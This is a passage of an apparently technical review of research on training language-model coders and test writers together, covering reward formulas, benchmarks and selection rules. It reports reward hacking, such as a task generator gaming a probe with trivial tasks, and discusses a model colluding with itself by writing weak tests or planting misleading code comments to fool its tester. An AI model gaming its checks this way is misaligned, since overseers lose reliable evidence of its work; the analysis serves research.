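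Much newer models face the same trade-off. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write sets of tests from a specification, then ran the tests on a correct program written by a person. The program passed the whole set in only 30% to 56% of cases. One wrong test makes the program fail the set, so individual tests were probably right more often. The correct program passed Fable 5's sets most often, but those sets caught only 13% of wrong programs, while GLM-5.2's caught 84%. The last two figures are rough because they are based on 7 and 20 software projects.

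### Did the tester need a moving target?

CURE's experiments don't include a tester trained on a fixed collection of wrong programs. Without this control, we can't tell whether the tester benefits from training on the coder's current mistakes or would learn as much from old ones.

Xu and colleagues come closer to testing this. Their tester sees the program it has to break, and a reference program checks its expected outputs. The tester first earns a reward for any correct test. Once it is accurate enough, it earns a reward only for correct tests that a recent wrong program fails. They added the first stage because a small model that started with the second stage earned almost no reward for long periods. As in CURE, only the trusted tests determine the coder's reward.

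They compared this method with fine-tuning on a fixed set of programs and tests written by a stronger model. On the TACO benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of tasks with one program and 35.4% when it used its own tests to choose among 16, a gain of 11.3 points. The fine-tuned model went from 18.9% to 27.3%, a gain of 8.4. On LiveCodeBench, choosing among 32 programs added 11.8 points for their model and 12.5 for the fine-tuned one. Training on changing programs and tests therefore shows no consistent advantage in selection. The two methods also differ in how they train the model, so the comparison can't settle the question.

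CURE's tester learned more than the habits of its own coder. When the trained 4-billion-parameter model wrote the tests for choosing among GPT-4o-mini's programs, accuracy was 5.5 percentage points higher than with GPT-4o-mini's own tests. For the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was 1.8 points.

### Letting the generated tests pay the coder

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues did use generated tests as the coder's reward. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 150 steps with trusted tests, and again for 150 steps with tests written by their finished 4-billion-parameter tester. The improvements were comparable in writing programs, writing tests and choosing the best of 16. This suggests that a trained tester could supply rewards for tasks that have no tests.

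However, the tester had learned from trusted tests, so the coder's training still depended on them indirectly. The tester was also a much better programmer than the coder, despite being smaller. It solved 74.6% of LiveBench tasks with one program, while the coder solved 36.4% before training. Its tests could therefore teach the coder things that a tester of the coder's own ability might get wrong. Wang and colleagues tried this with only one coder and one tester, and they leave training without any trusted tests to future work.

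A run of 150 steps may also be too short to reveal the main danger, which is that the coder learns to share the tester's mistakes. The theorem treats p00 as fixed, but rewarding a coder for passing generated tests also rewards it for passing the wrong ones, which pushes p00 up. In the example with p_u = 0.6 and p01 = 0.4, a rise in p00 from 0.2 to 0.9 would remove the correct program's advantage. CURE's main training avoids this pressure because it doesn't reward the coder for passing generated tests.

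## What happens when the test writer is paid to make programs fail?

CURE rewards its tester for tests that separate right programs from wrong ones, and these tests never affect the coder's reward. *Code-A1* (Aozhe Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the two compete. The coder gets a higher reward when its programs pass the tester's tests, and the tester gets a higher reward when they fail. Hillis's networks and parasites competed in much the same way, but a language model's test can contain a wrong answer, which a parasite couldn't. Code-A1 therefore checks every test by running it on a reference solution.

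### How the contest is scored

The coder and the tester are separate models, both built from the same starting model. For each task, training works as follows:

1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. For each program, the tester reads the task and the program and writes eight sets of five tests.
3. The system runs each test's input on the reference solution. It discards the test if the reference raises an error or if the set already contains the same test. If only the expected output is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference's output and keeps the test.
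4. The system runs each program on the tests written for it, and also on stored tests that earlier programs failed.

This is white-box testing because the tester sees the program, whereas CURE's black-box tester sees only the task. Every set must contain exactly five tests, so the tester can't limit its risk by submitting a single easy test, and it can't submit a large number of guesses.

The coder's reward is the average of two pass rates:

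coder's reward = (share of stored tests passed + share of new tests passed) / 2

If the task has no stored tests yet, only the new ones count. The tester's reward has two parts, and α sets the balance between them:

tester's reward = α × validity + (1 − α) × difficulty

Validity is the share of the five tests that are right as the tester wrote them. Without stored tests, difficulty is 1 minus the share of new tests that the program passes. With stored tests, it is

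difficulty = (share of stored tests passed − share of new tests passed + 1) / 2

Suppose the tester is trying to make program B fail, which returns the last element of a list instead of the largest. There are no stored tests, and the correct program A is the reference. The table shows the reward the tester would get for each of four test sets.

| Set of five tests | Validity | Difficulty | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
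|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tests that B passes, such as `[5]` → 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Inputs that B gets wrong, with wrong expected outputs, such as `[9, 2]` → 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right tests that B fails, such as `[3, 1]` → 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The earlier tests t1 to t5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |

In the last row, t1, t2 and t3 are right, so the validity is 3/5. The system keeps t4 but changes its output from 2 to 9, and it throws out t5 because A raises an error on an empty list. B passes two of the four remaining tests.

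At α = 0, predicting outputs correctly doesn't increase the tester's reward, because the reference corrects any wrong outputs, and at α = 1, finding faults doesn't increase it. The third row is the single best choice only when α is strictly between 0 and 1.

The formula still gives the highest reward to a valid test set that no program can pass. Cartlidge's reduced virulence rewarded such tests less, but Code-A1 has no similar limit. The tester is held back instead by having to work out the right output itself, which is harder for harder inputs.

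### The Mistake Book

The Mistake Book stores failed tests in a separate list for each task, with a count beside each test. A failure raises the count by one, a pass lowers it by one, and the system deletes a test when its count reaches zero. When the task comes up again, the system brings back the tests with the highest counts. Earlier coevolutionary searches used archives for a similar purpose.

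The stored tests matter to the coder partly because they are the same for all eight programs, whereas the tester writes separate new tests for each program. A program that agrees with the reference on every test scores 1 whatever the tester writes, but if two programs are wrong, the one that happened to get easier tests looks better. O'Reilly and colleagues raised the same problem about solutions scored against different opponents.

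For the tester, the only effect of the stored tests is to halve the weight of difficulty. Wang and colleagues intend the difficulty term to reward tests that are harder than the stored ones, but GRPO compares the eight sets of tests written for one program, and that program's pass rate on the stored tests is the same in all eight rewards. Subtracting the group's mean removes that pass rate but leaves the division by 2. At α = 0.5, validity therefore counts twice as much as difficulty once a task has stored tests.

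The Mistake Book also had few chances to affect training. Training lasted 111 steps, about three passes through 9,688 tasks, so each task's stored tests could be reused at most twice.

### How much better did the programs get?

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes. They compared Code-A1 with ordinary reinforcement learning on the dataset's trusted tests, and with self-play, in which one model writes both the programs and the tests. The table gives the average score on three coding benchmarks, measured with 32 programs per task.

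| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Trusted tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scores highest at every model size, but its lead over trusted tests is only 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs and no error bars. Sampling 32 programs per task makes each model's score more precise, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if training were repeated. Three small leads in the same direction are weak evidence that Code-A1 is better, but decent evidence that tests written by a model and corrected by a reference solution can do about as well as the tests that came with the dataset.

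Those trusted tests may not have been a strong baseline. Wang and colleagues call them human-annotated, but they come from KodCode, a self-described synthetic dataset. Code-A1 also relied on them to some extent. Before the contest began, the team fine-tuned the tester to write tests in the right format, and the fine-tuning data they describe uses the trusted tests as example answers.

Another experiment helps separate the effect of good tests from the effect of tests that change during training. Wang and colleagues used the finished 1.5-billion-parameter tester, which had trained against a changing coder, to write a fixed set of tests. They then trained a new coder on that set. It averaged 56.75, compared with 56.95 when coder and tester trained together and 56.23 with the trusted tests. So most of the small lead over trusted tests remained even though the new coder's tests never changed.

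Training the tester also adds little when its tests are used to choose among finished programs. With the 3-billion-parameter models, using an untrained tester's tests to pick the best of 16 programs raised the trained coder's score from 66.15 to 67.45. Using the trained tester's tests raised it to 67.81.

Wang and colleagues then ran the smallest model with parts of the system removed. They measured test quality by multiplying the tests' accuracy by their mutation score, the percentage of deliberately broken programs that the tests catch.

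| Version | Average code score | Test accuracy | Mutation score | Combined test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 56.95 | 27.05 | 26.41 | 7.14 |
| Tester writes inputs only | 56.59 | 11.18 | 21.72 | 2.43 |
| Tester can't see the program | 55.00 | 23.77 | 23.52 | 5.59 |
| No Mistake Book | 55.78 | 25.50 | 27.41 | 6.99 |

Hiding the program from the tester lowered the coder's score the most, by nearly two points. Removing the Mistake Book lowered it by 1.17 points on average, which Wang and colleagues attribute to old bugs coming back. But the score fell by 3 points on one benchmark (HumanEval+) and rose by 0.6 on another (MBPP+). With single runs, a change of that size on one benchmark could be luck.

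The version without predicted outputs is the closest to Hillis's work, where the parasites also proposed only inputs. The coder lost only 0.36 points, but the tester became much worse, because it wasn't trained to work out answers and so couldn't write a complete test by itself. Predicted outputs therefore matter if someone wants to use the tester later on tasks without a reference, but hardly at all if the aim is only to train the coder.

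### Right tests or hard tests?

The paper's best evidence on how tests degrade comes from varying α. At α = 1, where the tester is rewarded only for validity, it settled on trivial tests. The coder's reward was high because these tests were easy to pass, but the coder learned less from them.

At α = 0, where the tester is rewarded only for making programs fail, training became unstable. The tester's output grew more random, and it found hard tests by chance instead of learning what makes a test hard. Its combined test score ended at 3.94, compared with 7.14 at α = 0.5. The model had scored 3.63 untrained and 4.35 after fine-tuning, before self-play began, so rewarding only failures made the tester slightly worse.

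This happened even though the reference corrected the wrong outputs before any program was checked against them. The experiment therefore shows how a tester loses the ability to write correct tests, but not what a coder would learn from incorrect ones.

Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness in testers rewarded only for writing correct tests. They compared their two-stage training, whose second stage rewards only tests that expose a wrong program, with a version that rewarded any correct test throughout. They used each tester to help choose among 16 programs already filtered by trusted example tests. The generated tests added 0.9 points to accuracy with the simpler reward and 3.1 points with the two-stage training.

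The clearest measurements of the conflict come from *ATGen*, whose tester also sees the program it has to break. *ATGen* records how often the expected output is right and how often a test is both right and exposes the fault. It also records how often the input would expose the fault if somebody else supplied the right output. Changing the reward moved these figures as follows:

| What the reward pays for | Right output | Input exposes the fault | Right output and exposes the fault |
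|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs, and inputs that expose faults, separately | 44.67% | 62.56% | 30.07% |
| Only tests that do both | 67.72% | 47.53% | 29.74% |
| Right outputs, tests that do both, and format | 65.64% | 47.09% | 30.29% |

Inputs that break programs are often unusual cases, and a model finds it harder to predict the right output for them. A separate reward for such inputs produced far more of them, but the tester got more outputs wrong, and the share of usable tests stayed near 30% under every reward. If a reference solution supplied the outputs, the tester in the first row would be by far the most useful, because 62.56% of its inputs expose a fault. Without a reference solution, all three testers are about equally useful. This is consistent with Code-A1's coder getting slightly worse when the tester stopped predicting outputs.

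A reward can also fail more completely than it did in these experiments. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trained a model to generate practice tasks instead of tests. A probe, a predictor trained on earlier results, scored each task's likely usefulness. The generator learned to get high scores by producing many tasks of one kind. When a second probe penalised that kind, the generator switched to very easy string-manipulation tasks. In that run, 99.7% of its tasks were valid, but the model they were meant to challenge solved 88.6% of them on all eight attempts, and only 1.8% counted as useful. Each variant had only one run. The result resembles α = 1 in Code-A1, where nearly all of the generator's output was acceptable but almost none was informative.

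The opposite danger is that the tester writes only tests like t4, which every program fails. Code-A1 doesn't examine this case, because even at α = 0 the reference corrects such a test before it counts.

### Does one model collude with itself?

Wang and colleagues use two models because they expect a single model to cheat if it sees its own programs while writing tests for them. It could write trivial tests, and the reward it gained as a coder would make up for the reward it lost as a tester. They call this self-collusion.

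The arithmetic supports them if the two rewards are added together. Suppose α is 0.5, there are no stored tests and all the new tests are valid:

| New tests the program passes | Coder's reward | Tester's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

If the program passes a share p of the tests, the two roles' rewards sum to 1 + αp. Easier tests raise this total when α is above 0. When α = 0, the total is 1, so one role can gain only what the other loses.

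But GRPO doesn't have to add the rewards. It can compare each set of tests with other sets, and each program with other programs. The trivial set then earns 0.5 where a harder set earns 0.7, so training makes the trivial set less likely. The coder's extra reward is credited only to the program. Sharing weights between the two roles doesn't by itself reward the model for writing weak tests, so collusion requires some other way for the coder's gain to count in the tester's favour.

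The coder can influence the tests indirectly if the tester reads the program. A comment claiming that a faulty line handles every case might lead the tester to look elsewhere, which would increase the coder's reward. This could also happen when the coder and tester are separate models, but in both arrangements the tester's own reward gives it an incentive to ignore such comments.

The paper assumes collusion but doesn't measure it. The study it cites as evidence is about language models that tamper with their own rewards, not about coders and testers. Its self-play model could see only the task, so that it couldn't collude. The comparison between self-play and Code-A1 therefore changes both the number of models and whether the tester can see the program. It also changes how programs are scored, since self-play runs every program on the same tests.

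In ablations where the tester couldn't see the program, two models averaged 55.00 and one model averaged 55.88. Splitting the roles didn't help by itself, so any benefit probably came from letting the tester see the program. Even that benefit is hard to see in the tests themselves. When each tester wrote five tests, self-play's had a higher mutation score than Code-A1's at all three model sizes (55.57 against 53.14 for the largest). Code-A1's tests were more often correct, which gave it a narrow lead on the combined score.

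Xu and colleagues let one model see the programs while it wrote the tests, and it improved as both coder and tester. The coder is rewarded only for passing trusted tests, so the model can't earn more as a coder by writing weak ones. This prevents collusion in a different way, without a second model.

They also found some benefit in keeping the roles together. On the TACO benchmark, their smaller model solved 12.3% of tasks with one program and 20.5% when it used its own tests to choose among 16. When tests from a model trained only as a tester were used to choose among the same programs, the figure was 18.8%. Neither paper ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train one model that sees its own programs, earns coding reward from its own tests and gets separate credit for each role.

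### Harder programs for the tester

Another way to put pressure on the tester is to find faulty programs that its current tests miss. *ATGen* does this without training a coder. For each faulty program in its data, the tester writes a test. If the test exposes the fault, the system asks GPT-4o-mini for new solutions to the same task, up to a fixed number of times, and looks for one that passes this test but fails the trusted tests. That program then replaces the old one. Because GPT-4o-mini is not trained, the programs become harder to expose only through this selection.

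*ATGen* also trained a tester on a fixed collection of faulty programs, the comparison missing from the work on CURE. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter tester:

| Training | Right output | Right output and exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.56% | 14.37% |
| Fixed faulty programs | 71.56% | 34.02% |
| Programs replaced once a test exposes them | 74.42% | 36.99% |

Of the 22.6-point gain in useful tests, 19.7 points came without a changing opponent, and replacing the programs added 3.0. The 3.0 is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 36.22% instead of 36.99% for the same method. A changing opponent seems to help a tester somewhat, but most of the gain comes from ordinary training against a reference.

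How the new programs are found also matters. When *ATGen* had GPT-4o-mini plant a subtle bug that would get past the test, the share of useful tests fell to 32.71%, lower than with the fixed collection. The paper suggests that planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally. When the limit on searching for natural mistakes rose from 10 attempts to 30, slightly more of the tester's inputs exposed faults, but the share of correct outputs dropped from 74.1% to 70.7%.

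Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained both sides, but one at a time. Their method, UTRL, first trains a tester against the current coder and then trains the coder on the new tester's tests. The tester sees only the task. Its reward is again a weighted sum of two parts:

- Discrimination is the share of sampled programs that fail at least one valid test. If four of six programs fail, it is 0.67.
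- Validity is the number of valid tests divided by the number written, or by a set minimum if the tester wrote fewer.

The minimum keeps the test writer from getting a validity of 1 with a single trivial test. If the minimum is ten, for example, that test would get 0.1.

UTRL drops invalid tests before it scores the programs, whereas Code-A1 repairs tests whose only fault is a wrong output. A 4-billion-parameter coder trained with UTRL solved 15.3% of the TACO evaluation tasks, against 15.9% for the same model trained on trusted tests. Here too, generated tests worked nearly as well as trusted ones when a reference solution screened them.

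The contest brought no notable improvement after its second round. The tester's discrimination on evaluation tasks was 0.626 at the end of the first round. It fell to 0.375 against the retrained coder, and further training raised it only to 0.447. Part of the drop was unavoidable, because correct programs pass every valid test and the retrained coder presumably wrote more of them. But if about 15% of its programs were correct, a discrimination of 0.447 means that nearly half of the wrong ones still passed every valid test. Lee and colleagues think that a larger tester could keep improving for more rounds.

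### What the reference solution decides

Each of these contests gets its right answers from outside the contest:

| | Code-A1 | *ATGen* | UTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester sees the program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source of the programs | A coder trained at the same time | GPT-4o-mini, untrained | A coder trained in turn with the tester |
| Test with a wrong expected output | Corrected and kept, but lowers validity | Earns nothing for accuracy or for exposing a fault | Dropped, and lowers validity |
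| What training requires | A reference solution for each of 9,688 tasks | A reference solution and human-written tests for each task | A reference solution for each of 15,249 tasks |

Lee and colleagues say UTRL has an advantage over CURE because it needs no trusted tests. This helps in practice because solutions are easier to collect than good tests. But a solution contains at least as much information as a set of tests, because it gives an output for every input it can run on. The tester in these systems chooses where to look for faults, using the reference to determine what counts as one.

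The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) treats agreeing with a reference program and detecting a violation of the requirements as different kinds of evidence. For example, if the requirements for a sorting program don't fix the order of items with equal keys, a test that requires one order will reject a correct program that uses another.

Code-A1's example has this problem. The task is to find all sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target, without repeats. One of the coder's programs passed all the trusted tests but listed some answers twice. The trained tester exposed this with a good test, `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]` with a target of 0, where the only answer is `[-2, 1, 1]`. But when there are several answers, the tests compare the whole list with the reference's list. The task doesn't specify an order, so a correct program that returned the answers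 in a different order would fail.

Such differences matter more when the tester is rewarded for failures. A correct program that differs from the reference in a permitted way is easy to make fail, and the tester gets the same reward for exposing that difference as for finding a bug. The same applies to inputs outside the specification. If the reference for the largest-element task returned 0 for an empty list, t5 would pass the check. The correct program A would then fail t5, and the tester would learn to write more tests like it.

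The Mistake Book could then keep these tests in use, because it brings back the ones that programs fail most often. In two of the few entries the paper prints, with 10 and 12 recorded failures, the expected answer is "false" when a function named `can_rearrange_to_palindrome` receives "aaa" or "aa" together with the number 1. Both strings are already palindromes. The number may change the question so that "false" is correct, but the paper shows the tests without the task. During training, a hard test and a mistake in the reference would both be recorded as repeated failures.

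## Can a programmer and a test writer check each other with no reference answer?

Code-A1, ATGen and UTRL get their correct answers from a reference solution, and CURE gets them from trusted tests. Many tasks have neither. A model can still write several programs and several tests for these tasks and run every program on every test. A program is probably right if it passes many of the tests, and a test is probably right if many of the programs pass it.

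This can work because there are many ways to get an answer wrong but often only one way to get it right. Suppose a model works out the expected output of a test ten times and is right four times. The right answer wins a vote by four to one if the six wrong answers all differ, but loses by six to four if they are all the same. So agreement can find the right answer even when most answers are wrong, as long as the errors aren't shared. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument to filter tests, and concede that it may fail when several wrong outputs are consistent with one another.

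Agreement might be good enough to pick a program from a fixed sample but not to train a model on. Even if a model improves over a few rounds of training on agreement, that doesn't show that agreement can replace a reference answer indefinitely.

### When three programs share a misreading

Suppose the task is again to return the largest element of a list, and a model writes four programs. Program A is correct. The other three, M1, M2 and M3, return the element furthest from zero. The tester writes five tests and usually misreads the task in the same way, but it gets the last test right.

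| Test | A (correct) | M1, M2 and M3 |
|---|---|---|
| `[2, 9]` → 9 | pass | pass |
| `[-7, 3]` → -7 | fail | pass |
| `[-4, 1, 2]` → -4 | fail | pass |
| `[-5, 4]` → -5 | fail | pass |
| `[-8, 6]` → 6 | pass | fail |
| Passes | 2 | 4 |

A common selection rule puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group and scores the group:

score = tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

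Program A, alone in its group, scores 2. The other three score 4 × √3, or about 6.9, so the only correct program comes last. If the winner then determines which tests are kept, the three wrong tests stay and the only test that exposes the misreading, `[-8, 6]` → 6, is dropped.

The table shows no sign of a problem. If the task had been to return the element furthest from zero, the same programs and tests would have produced the same table, and the winner would have been correct.

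### Picking from a fixed sample

*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection rules on the same programs and tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo, by then an old model, had written about 200 programs and 500 tests for each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks.

| How the program was chosen | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4 | 58.8 | 66.8 |
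| Most tests passed | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| Best-scoring group (CodeT) | 78.1 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Weighted tests (ACES-O) | 84.2 | 74.4 | 72.4 |

All three rules beat a random choice on every benchmark. ACES does best because it gives some tests more weight than others. It sets one test aside, ranks the programs by the remaining tests, and checks whether the programs that pass the set-aside test rank near the top. Tests that fit the ranking get more weight.

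This helps when only a minority of the tests are misleading. If most are, the method can give weight to the wrong ones. In the example, the ranking without `[-8, 6]` → 6 puts A at the bottom. Only A passes that test, so the test looks misleading and gets no weight, while the three tests based on the misreading fit the ranking and keep their weight.

Sun and colleagues prove that their simpler version favours the right tests, on average, if correct programs pass clearly more of the tests than wrong ones do. This is essentially CURE's condition that μ is positive. The example doesn't meet it, because A passes 40% of the tests and the wrong programs pass 80%. On 52 MBPP problems where correct programs had no such advantage, the best version of ACES still found correct programs for 16. On the 14 problems with the most misleading tests, no method found a correct program for more than one problem.

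A weak tester can make the choice of program worse. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ranked its own programs by its own tests, and the share of MBPP problems it solved fell from 38.6% to 35.0%.

Choosing better programs doesn't show that the tests are right, a distinction Liang and colleagues also make in their survey. Taherkhani and colleagues measured the tests directly. In their method, ConVerTest, a model writes the input for each test and completes the test several times, and the most common version is kept. The model also writes several programs and reviews each one against a list of questions. ConVerTest then uses the group score to pick the best program and discards every test that program fails.

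To measure the result, they ran the tests on the benchmarks' reference programs, which ConVerTest itself never used. The last column below is an approximation calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark and model | Valid tests before filtering | Valid tests after | Invalid tests that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Gemma | 51% | 90% | 10% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, Qwen3-Coder | 76% | 91% | 30% |
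| BigCodeBench-Hard, GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 86% | 40% |
| LBPP, Gemma | 53% | 84% | 20% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 73% | 88% | 35% |
| LBPP, GPT-5-Mini | 77% | 84% | 60% |

The filter works, and it kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests. Most of the improvement came from checking programs and tests against each other. When Taherkhani and colleagues removed the voting and the reviews, so that the model wrote each test and program in one go, filtering still raised the valid share of Gemma's LBPP tests from 38% to 76%.

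But an invalid test, meaning one the reference fails, survives the filter only if the chosen program gives the same wrong answer the test expects. The filter removed 80% to 90% of Gemma's invalid tests but only about 40% of GPT-5-Mini's on LBPP. We would expect this if a weaker model makes many scattered mistakes, while more of a stronger model's remaining mistakes are shared between its programs and its tests.

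Some of the survivors may not be mistakes. Taherkhani and colleagues examined 100 invalid tests and traced 12 to unclear task descriptions, where the reference may have followed a different reading. Another 28 checked for behaviour that the task description didn't specify. They argue that carefully written programs will expose such tests, but this works only if the programs aren't based on the same assumption.

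### Searching for one answer at a time

*CoCoEvo* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) evolves programs and tests together instead of relying on a fixed sample. It starts afresh on every problem and never retrains the model, so an error on one problem doesn't carry over to the next, although the model may misread a similar task in the same way.

CoCoEvo keeps ten programs and runs for ten rounds. A language model performs mutation by rewriting a program with a different approach, and crossover by combining two programs. Early rounds use mostly mutation and later rounds mostly crossover. The model also writes new tests, given the best current program and the lines of it that the existing tests don't run.

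Each program gets its group's score from the formula above. Each test gets two scores:

confidence = (sum of the scores of the programs that pass the test) / (number of programs)

discrimination = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of programs that pass the test. Discrimination is 0 if all or none of them pass and 1 if exactly half do. CoCoEvo uses Pareto selection, which keeps a test only if no other test beats it on one score while at least matching it on the other. It then drops tests whose confidence is below average.

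A test like t4, which every program fails, scores 0 on both measures, and so does a fair test that no program passes yet. The measures can still favor a shared misreading. In the example, the three tests that share the misreading have a confidence of 5.2 and a discrimination of 0.81. The test that exposes the misreading has the same discrimination but a confidence of only 0.5, so Pareto selection drops it.

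Li and colleagues tried CoCoEvo on 80 LeetCode contest problems with the sample inputs and outputs removed. Every method could call the model up to 100 times to write or repair programs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoEvo | 49.75 | 55.75 | 45.00 | 76.25 |
| Best-scoring group (CodeT) | 46.25 | 47.50 | 41.25 | 72.50 |
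| Most tests passed | 37.50 | 44.50 | 31.00 | 68.25 |
| Random choice | 35.25 | 44.00 | 32.00 | 69.00 |
| Repair after failed tests (Self-Repair) | 33.00 | 42.00 | 29.25 | 60.75 |

Counting passes barely helped here. Repairing programs to satisfy the model's own tests made results worse, because the model damaged good code to pass wrong tests. Grouping was more reliable, and CoCoEvo did best with all four models.

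The experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B show how much depends on the way the search rewards tests:

| How tests were selected | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| More failures are better | 37.00% |
| No evolution of the tests | 51.75% |
| More passes are better | 51.50% |
| Confidence only | 51.50% |
| Confidence and discrimination | 55.75% |

Rewarding tests for failures, as Hillis did, did worse than choosing a program at random (44%). Hillis could reward failures safely because his tests had no expected outputs that could be wrong, but here faulty tests took over the population. The gap between this rule and the best one is about 15 of the 80 problems, which is probably too large to be luck.

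The evidence that evolving the tests improves the result is weaker. Two of the rules did no better than keeping the tests fixed, and the best rule led to only about three more solved problems. Li and colleagues repeated the final choice of program five times, but that doesn't show how much the result would vary between complete searches.

The share of tests with correct outputs peaked in the second round and then slowly declined. Li and colleagues suspect that selecting tests for how well they distinguish between programs let in some with wrong outputs. Showing the tester a possibly faulty program may also have contributed, since Konstantinou and colleagues found that this makes a tester catch fewer faults.

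### Training on agreement

Lin and colleagues used agreement between programs and tests to train the model itself. In their method, Sol-Ver, Llama 3.1 8B acts as both solver and verifier. The model first writes about 103,000 programming problems based on snippets of open-source code. For each problem, it then writes several programs and a set of tests, working out each expected output several times and taking the most common answer.

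If at least one program passes all the tests, Sol-Ver treats that program and the tests as correct. Programs that fail become rejected examples, as do the other outputs the model proposed for the same test inputs. The model first learns to imitate the accepted programs and tests. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then makes accepted answers more likely than rejected ones.

Sol-Ver is also designed to prevent easy agreement between programs and tests. It picks tests that together run as many branches of the code as possible, and it favours varied expected outputs. If the expected output were always "true", a program that always returned "true" would pass every test.

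In the first round, Sol-Ver produced a program and tests that agreed for only 45% of the problems, and it discarded the rest. When Lin and colleagues instead accepted programs that passed any of the tests, they had twice as many training pairs, but the model solved only 36.0% of MBPP problems, fewer than before training. Requiring programs to pass more than 75% of the tests worked about as well as requiring them to pass all of them.

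They ran three rounds and measured the model on the benchmarks' trusted answers:

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, MBPP | 38.60% | 40.80% | 40.80% | 41.00% |
| Problems solved, LiveCodeBench | 18.23% | 25.97% | 26.38% | 27.24% |
| Right test outputs, MBPP | 42.68% | 49.50% | 51.01% | 51.76% |
| Right test outputs, LiveCodeBench | 20.14% | 37.09% | 40.65% | 41.50% |
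| Wrong programs that pass, MBPP | 12.75% | 10.32% | 10.06% | 9.60% |
| Wrong programs that pass, LiveCodeBench | 20.76% | 19.34% | 19.05% | 18.63% |

The model improved on every measure, most of all in predicting test outputs. The paper's headline gain of 17.49% in test generation matches the average relative fall in the last two rows, not the rise in accuracy. In one test, the correct output is the number of whole minutes in 3,781 seconds, which is 63. The model predicted 3 after the first round, 61 after the second and 63 after the third.

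Most of the improvement came in the first round, including 7.7 of the 9.0 points gained in solving LiveCodeBench problems. Some of it may come from the model learning the required answer format, which Lin and colleagues list among the improvements. For the third round's training data, they required programs to pass the tests of both earlier versions of the model. Combining the two versions raised test accuracy by at most 0.11 points over the second version alone, so the first version added almost nothing as a second checker.

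In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three models for 150 steps, rewarding agreement between programs and tests. The coder earns 1 if the selection rule picks the group containing its program, and 0 otherwise. The tester earns a point if a program from that group passes its test, plus a bonus for catching deliberately broken copies of the program. The bonus discourages trivial tests. Before training, they removed problems whose pass/fail tables showed too little variety, because the models would learn little from them.

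The table shows average coding scores on four benchmarks. Fan and colleagues tried four selection rules, so the last row gives a range.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 4 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 30.4 | 34.7 |
| Coder only, fixed generated tests | 17.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Coder only, new generated tests | 16.6 | 30.3 | 32.9 |
| Coder and tester | 18.8–20.2 | 33.5–34.6 | 35.1–39.8 |

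Training both roles helped with every selection rule, while training only the coder made it slightly worse in some cases and clearly worse in others. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the tester. In the coder-only runs, a program had to pass every generated test to get any reward, so one wrong test could reduce all the rewards to zero, whereas ZeroCoder's selection rules tolerate some wrong tests.

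The gain for the largest model ranged from 0.4 to 5.1 points depending on the selection rule, and finding the best rule required trusted answers. With three of the four rules, that model's tests caught more broken programs on LiveCodeBench, but the share of tests that were correct fell from 84.4% to between 68.4% and 75.2%.

Fan and colleagues also checked the selected programs against official tests during training. With fixed selection rules, the share of selected programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose. They call this selector drift and attribute it to the rules' assumptions no longer holding as the coder and tester change.

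Their remedy uses ten problems with known answers. Before each training step, the system tries 80 settings of one selection rule on those problems and keeps the setting that picks correct programs most often. The ten problems also supply ordinary rewards. This method raised the largest model's score to 42.2. Without the bonus for catching broken programs, the score was 35.3, barely above that of the untrained model.

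### Can agreement replace a reference indefinitely?

Sol-Ver and ZeroCoder are good evidence that a model can improve for a while by training on agreement. But Sol-Ver ran for only three rounds and ZeroCoder for 150 steps. Sol-Ver's gains had already become small, and ZeroCoder's selection sometimes grew less reliable.

In the example with the shared misreading, longer training could reinforce the error. If programs in the winning group earn 1 and the others earn 0, GRPO gives M1, M2 and M3 an advantage of +0.58 each and the correct program −1.73, so training makes the correct reading rarer. Once all the sampled programs share the misreading, they earn the same reward, and that task no longer provides any signal that could reverse the change. Training on other tasks might still correct it.

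As with CURE, writing more tests doesn't solve this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) treats selecting programs with generated tests as a way to estimate how likely each program is to be correct. More tests make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct a misreading that most of the tests share.

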